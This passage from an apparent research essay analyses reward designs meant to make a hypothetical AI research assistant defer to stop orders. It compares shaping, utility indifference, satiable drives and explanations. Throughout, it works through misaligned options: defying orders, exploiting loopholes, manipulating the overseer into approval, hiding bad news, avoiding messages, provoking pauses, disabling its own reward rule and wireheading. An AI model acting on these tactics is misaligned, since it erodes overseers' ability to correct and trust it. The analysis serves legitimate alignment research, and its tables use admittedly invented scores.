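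He would rely on the AGI's own foresight to preserve what matters to it. But he admits that hard thinking about philosophy could unsettle the AGI's concepts even without new technology, and even if the AGI only gave advice. For a deferential system, foresight helps only while its idea of deference stays close to the overseer's. An assistant that already counted trimming its reports as deference would use the same foresight to make sure it could keep trimming them.

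## Which reward designs soften the clash?

If a designer can't perfect a system's concept of deference, they can instead change the rewards so that mistakes in the concept do less harm. Researchers have studied several such changes, mostly for other purposes. We can compare them by how they affect the research assistant's choice after a stop order. It can carry on (Plan A), stop and wait (Plan B), launch a run that the order doesn't literally cover (Plan C), or steer the overseer into saying yes (Plan D).

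| Plan | Deference, as assessed | Rival drives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on | −8 | +7 | −1 |
| B: stop and wait | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| C: launch an uncovered run | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| D: steer the overseer to a yes | +2 | +5 | 7 |

These scores are invented, so they can show how a design works but not how well it would work in practice. The experimental evidence comes from simple reinforcement learners, language models, animals and children, none of which had an engineered deference drive.

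### A head start for deference

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner, usually to speed up learning. A designer might give the assistant a 4-point bonus whenever it halts a process on request. But if every halt earned the bonus, the assistant could collect it repeatedly by starting and stopping the same process.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults in shaping to the form of the bonus, and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state of the world a number called its potential, written Φ (phi). Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

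F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later intermediate terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the assistant started. Every plan therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan doesn't change.

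For example, suppose the state "stopped and waiting" has a potential of 10, the states before and after it have a potential of zero, and γ is 0.9. Stopping earns the assistant an extra 9 points. Leaving that state one step later loses it 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9, so it gains nothing overall. If the starting state has a potential of 2, the four plans total −3, −2, 2 and 5, and Plan D still scores seven points more than honest obedience.

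Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, except rescaling all the rewards together, may produce a best policy that is worse under the original rewards, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. A designer who wants deference to outweigh other rewards more often needs a change outside that set, and so loses the guarantee that nothing else will change.

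Potential-based shaping affects what the assistant learns first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it produces the same updates as including the potentials in the learner's initial value estimates. A potential of 4 for being stopped is therefore like an inborn belief that being stopped is worth 4 points. If being stopped is actually worth nothing, and each experience corrects a tenth of the error, the estimate falls to about 1.4 after ten experiences and 0.02 after fifty.

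A head start could still be useful because the theorem describes the best policy, while a real learner may settle on a worse one when it stops trying alternatives. In the earlier example, the assistant gave up asking for permission and never found out that the overseer had become more generous. A head start might keep it asking for long enough to find out. However, it also makes a young assistant look more deferential than it will be later, so early tests would overstate its later deference.

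### Switching off the rivals

A designer could instead write a rule that switches off curiosity and achievement while a human request is pending. Only the deference scores would then count: −8 for carrying on, +3 for stopping, −1 for the uncovered run and +2 for steering the overseer (Plan D). Stopping would score highest without a stronger deference drive, but only one point above Plan D.

A biological parallel comes from *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014). In its theory, a strong need reduces the reward from anything that satisfies a different need. The paper cites evidence that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

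The rule would also protect against random errors in the deference assessor. In the earlier example, about one in three ways of continuing looked better than stopping. With the rival rewards off, a plan would need an error of more than 9 points, or 4.5 standard deviations, to look better than stopping, which would happen about once in 300,000 plans. The rule protects much less against systematic errors. If the assessor treats every yes from the overseer as obedience, and overrates some version of Plan D by one more point, that version ties with stopping.

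If the rule only weakened the rival rewards, to a fraction g of their normal strength, stopping would total 3 − 3g and Plan D would total 5g + 2, so stopping would win only if g were below one-eighth. That is the same ratio of deference to rival rewards as making deference eight times as strong, but only while a request is pending.

The designer would also have to decide what to switch off. Plan D ends with the overseer saying yes. The request is then no longer pending, so the rival rewards return, and a planner that looks ahead would still count those five points. The rule therefore has to reduce the appeal of future discoveries as well as the reward for present ones. This is easier if the system keeps a separate value estimate for each drive. If it has merged them into one, a learned value of 7 would still be about 2.4 after ten unrewarded experiences at a learning rate of 0.1. *Modeling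 the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory with an account of how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's present needs, which is roughly what the rule would require.

The main side effect is a motive to avoid requests. The assistant gets 7 points for uninterrupted work and 3 for stopping under this rule, so each stop order reduces its reward by 4. If one message in ten contains such an order, opening a message reduces its reward by 0.4 points on average. The assistant decides whether to open a message before the rule takes effect, when curiosity and achievement are still at full strength. It might mute the channel, work mostly at night, or write reports that raise no questions.

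A small reward for reading messages could offset this drawback, but it would not stop the assistant from discouraging people from sending them. The designer could also base the rule on the assistant's belief that the overseer wants it to stop. Ignoring the inbox would then bring no relief, just as, in Byrnes's account, closing your eyes doesn't remove the fear of a spider. However, a learned predictor would have to detect that belief, and it would make its own mistakes.

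The assistant might also object to the rule itself. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that people sometimes change their own rewards to suit their learned values. For example, an alcoholic might take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Similarly, an assistant that has come to love its research might try to disable a rule that keeps making it indifferent to that research.

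### Compensation for being paused

Another approach is to compensate the system for the reward it loses when it is interrupted. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2015 under the name "utility indifference". Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes it as giving an agent automatic "compensatory rewards" that remove the bias a single interruption might create. Ideally, the agent would have no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

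The paper illustrates the bias with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so going out earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay inside, although the human never meant to discourage it from going out.

In the stop-order example, the assistant loses 3 points from the rival drives when it obeys. Restoring those points raises Plan B from 0 to 3, still below Plan C at 4 and Plan D at 7. For the assistant to be indifferent to a pause, stopping has to be worth as much as uninterrupted work, which is 7. That requires a bonus of 7 points, and Plan B then only ties with Plan D.

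A reward of 8 points for pausing would break the tie, but a pause would then be worth one point more than working. The assistant could gain points by provoking pauses, perhaps by doing something slightly alarming whenever the overseer was watching. With these scores, any reward large enough to beat Plan D would also reward provocation.

The reward for stopping also depends on an estimate of the reward the assistant would have received by continuing. If the code takes this estimate from the assistant's own forecast, an assistant that is too optimistic about its experiment would be rewarded too much for stopping.

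Orseau and Armstrong's method leaves the rewards unchanged and alters what the agent learns from being interrupted. The operator temporarily takes over the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns as if it will not be interrupted again. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, values a situation by the best action available next, whereas Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes.

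Suppose an assistant can work in either of two laboratories. In the first, an overseer forces it to stop half its runs, and a completed run is worth 7 and a stopped one nothing. The second has no overseer, and each run is worth 5. A Q-learner values the supervised laboratory at 7 and stays there, because it learns from the best available action, which is to finish the run, even when it is forced to stop. A Sarsa learner learns from the action actually taken, so it values the supervised laboratory at the average result, 3.5, and moves to the other one. "Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes so if, after an interruption, it learns from an action it would have chosen itself.

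The proof for Q-learning requires a finite set of situations that the agent keeps revisiting, a correct reward function, and interruptions that sometimes fail to take effect, though the chance of failure can shrink towards zero. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable world. This suggests that high intelligence alone doesn't rule out safe interruption. But they left open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, and noted that interruptions announced in advance may need a completely different solution.

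Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises the idea roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. With no prediction error, the learned value of asking for permission in the earlier example would have stayed at zero instead of falling to −0.88 after twenty refusals. However, a brain-like system also needs to learn from these occasions that deferring is rewarding. The exemption would therefore have to cover the losses from rival drives but not the +3 for deference, which again requires separate estimates.

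Safe interruption also doesn't change how the assistant responds to a request. It prevents an agent from learning to avoid forced stops, but when the order is typed, the assistant can still choose any of the four plans. A brain-like planner might also predict interruptions even if they hadn't changed its learned values, since its model of itself would presumably include the fact that people sometimes take control.

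### Drives that can be satisfied

Curiosity might clash less with deference if the assistant could have enough of it. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, reward comes from bringing an internal quantity, such as blood sugar, closer to a desired level called the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin define the strength of the drive as

drive = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of need i and h*ᵢ is its setpoint. The numbers n and m control how the gaps combine, and Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

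With n = 4, m = 2 and curiosity as the only need, the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. If the assistant is 3 units short, a discovery that supplies one unit reduces the drive from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5. The next two discoveries give rewards of 3 and 1. A fourth would overshoot the setpoint and give a reward of −1.

This table assumes that all the rival scores shrink in the same proportion, reaching zero once the need has been met.

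| Reward for the next discovery | A: carry on | B: stop | C: uncovered run | D: steered yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | −3.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −8 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Obeying becomes steadily more attractive, but the assistant prefers it to Plan D only when its curiosity is almost satisfied. By then, the assistant also has little reason to do research for anyone.

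One practical advantage of satiation is that permitted work can make a forbidden experiment less rewarding. If an assistant is three units below its setpoint and the forbidden run would supply all three at once, the run is worth 9 points. After a permitted side study has supplied one unit, the same run is worth only 3 points, because it would now overshoot the setpoint. An overseer could therefore offer other interesting work before issuing a stop order.

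A long pause has the opposite effect. If the curiosity gap grows from 3 to 4 while the assistant waits, the next discovery is worth 7 instead of 5. Scaling all the rival scores up to match gives +1.8 for carrying on and −1.2 for stopping, so even open defiance now scores higher than obedience.

A designer could also treat a pending request as a need in the same formula. If the request created a deference gap of 6, the reward for the next discovery would fall from 5 to about 0.9, so the designer would not need a separate rule to switch off curiosity. But a curiosity gap of 3 would also reduce the reward for satisfying the request, from 36 to about 28.

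Homeostatic reward is also closely related to shaping, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. If Φ is minus the drive, the reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a shaping term, which doesn't affect the best policy. The rest is a small penalty for every step spent away from the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin's theory needs discounting because this penalty disappears when γ is 1. An agent could then stray dangerously far from the setpoint without reducing its total reward, as long as it eventually came back.

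The total reward for relieving needs is limited, since an agent can't relieve more need than it has. Some researchers consider such rewards safer than ones an agent can accumulate forever, though *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found that a limit doesn't prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward. The study trained agents on two small grid-world tasks, rewarding them for satisfying three needs, and gave them an action for directly changing the need levels that determined the reward. Wireheading occurred in both tasks. The assistant's equivalent would be to mark the overseer's request as resolved without acting on it.

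A bounded reward does not guarantee bounded behaviour. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, manage simple simulated quantities for 100 steps at a time. In one task, a model earned a point for each unit it consumed, but if it was more than 10 units above or below a target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. A model 12 units over the target that consumed 5 more would gain 5 points but add 50 to its penalty.

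The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began consuming without limit. When they had two quantities to balance, they sometimes pursued one and neglected the other. In other runs, they behaved well throughout. The simulations showed them every reward separately, and no strategy could increase the rewards by ignoring the targets, so the models weren't exploiting a loophole. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran only ten trials per model in each task and identified many of the patterns by reading the logs. The models also received the rewards as text and weren't trained on them, so the results are weak evidence about a learner with innate drives that satiate.

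Satiation doesn't correct the deference assessor's errors either. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate how much a food will help them, and therefore want saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Similarly, the assistant could get a yes from the overseer by hiding bad news, which could satisfy its deference need without giving the overseer any real control.

### Rewarding obedience and explaining orders

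*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) repeats Byrnes's warning that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. The same applies to penalties for defiance, so a designer might remove them and increase the reward for obedience.

The deference drive could keep the same eleven-point difference between Plans A and B by giving 0 for carrying on and +11 for stopping. Stopping then totals 8 and carrying on totals 7. If the overseer has probability p of noticing what the assistant does, stopping is worth 11p − 3, so an obedient assistant gains by being watched. Carrying on is worth 7 whatever p is, so a defiant assistant no longer gains by hiding.

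The loophole remains, however. With no penalty, Plan C totals 5. Plan D originally earned two-thirds as much deference reward as honest obedience. If that ratio holds, Plan D now earns 7.3 in deference reward, for a total of 12.3. Stopping is also worth one point more than uninterrupted work, so the assistant has a reason to provoke orders. Carrying on now has positive valence too, so the assistant might do it before considering stopping.

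Explaining an order can reduce the assistant's desire to disobey it. If the overseer says the instrument is faulty and the data are worthless, the assistant has less reason to want the data. An explanation can also correct the deference assessor. "Stop, because this solvent is leaking" shows that the order covers any other run that uses the solvent. Plan C's deference score might then fall from −1 to its true value of −6, lowering its total to −1, below honest obedience. Explaining that the overseer needs all the results before deciding might similarly correct Plan D's deference score, lowering its total to 0, level with stopping. But each reason also gives the assistant something to dispute, and a persuasive assistant could use the discussion to talk the overseer into approving what it wants.

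In a 1984 study, Richard Koestner and colleagues set limits on how messy young children could be while painting. They gave some children controlling limits, phrased as things the children must do. They gave others informational limits, which included reasons and acknowledged that the children might not feel like being tidy. Children in the controlling group later showed less interest in painting, and their pictures were less creative. Informational limits did not have these effects.

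The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a system to stay curious under supervision. But interest in painting corresponds to curiosity, the drive that competes with deference, so a limit that preserves it leaves the assistant just as inclined to resist the next stop order. The study also gives little reason to expect that explanations would make the assistant obey more reliably when nobody was watching.

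In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan concluded from a meta-analysis of 128 experiments that expected, tangible rewards for doing an interesting task generally made people less likely to continue it by choice, while praise tended to have the opposite effect. Judy Cameron, W. David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger countered that the harm appeared only under limited conditions, and that rewards for meeting a clear standard could maintain or even increase interest.

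These findings apply more to how an overseer should treat a brain-like system than to how a designer should write its rewards. A person can see an external prize as an attempt to control them, while an innate reward is part of what makes them want things. In Byrnes's model, a desire to defer would fade without innate rewards. A system with Approval Reward and pride might resent being bribed or ordered about, as people do, but an engineer could leave out whatever drive makes people value their independence. The human studies can't show how a system without that drive would behave.

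### How the designs compare

The table shows the totals after each change. The satiation row assumes that the next discovery is worth one point. The explanations row assumes that explanations correct every mistake about Plans C and D without changing the rival drives.

| Design | A | B | C | D | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | −3 | −2 | 2 | 5 | D |
| Rivals switched off | −8 | 3 | −1 | 2 | B |
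| Compensation of 7 | −1 | 7 | 4 | 7 | B and D tie |
| Rivals nearly satisfied | −6.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 3 | D |
| Reward for obedience only | 7 | 8 | 5 | 12.3 | D |
| Explanations | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | B and D tie |

Switching off the rival rewards or satisfying them reduces the motive to find a loophole, but only temporarily. Shaping hides the motive while the assistant is young. Compensation and rewards for obedience leave the motive at full strength and are meant to outweigh it. Explanations are the only one of these designs that corrects the assessor's errors. They can also weaken the motive when they show that the forbidden work isn't worth doing.

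Combining the designs could therefore work better than perfecting any one of them. With the rival rewards turned off and deference scored accurately, the plans total −8, +3, −6 and −5, so obeying leads by eight points instead of one. The assistant would still have a reason to avoid receiving orders.

Most of these designs depend only on visible events, such as a typed order, a halted process or a message of thanks. *Reward Function Design* calls such rewards "behaviorist", and Byrnes expects them all to end up encouraging misbehaviour that nobody notices.

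There is little research on this question. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience. In the essay's comments, he lists reward shaping and curiosity drives among the topics the field should include. None of the experiments described here gave an agent both a deference drive and competing drives, then compared how often it found a loophole under different reward designs.
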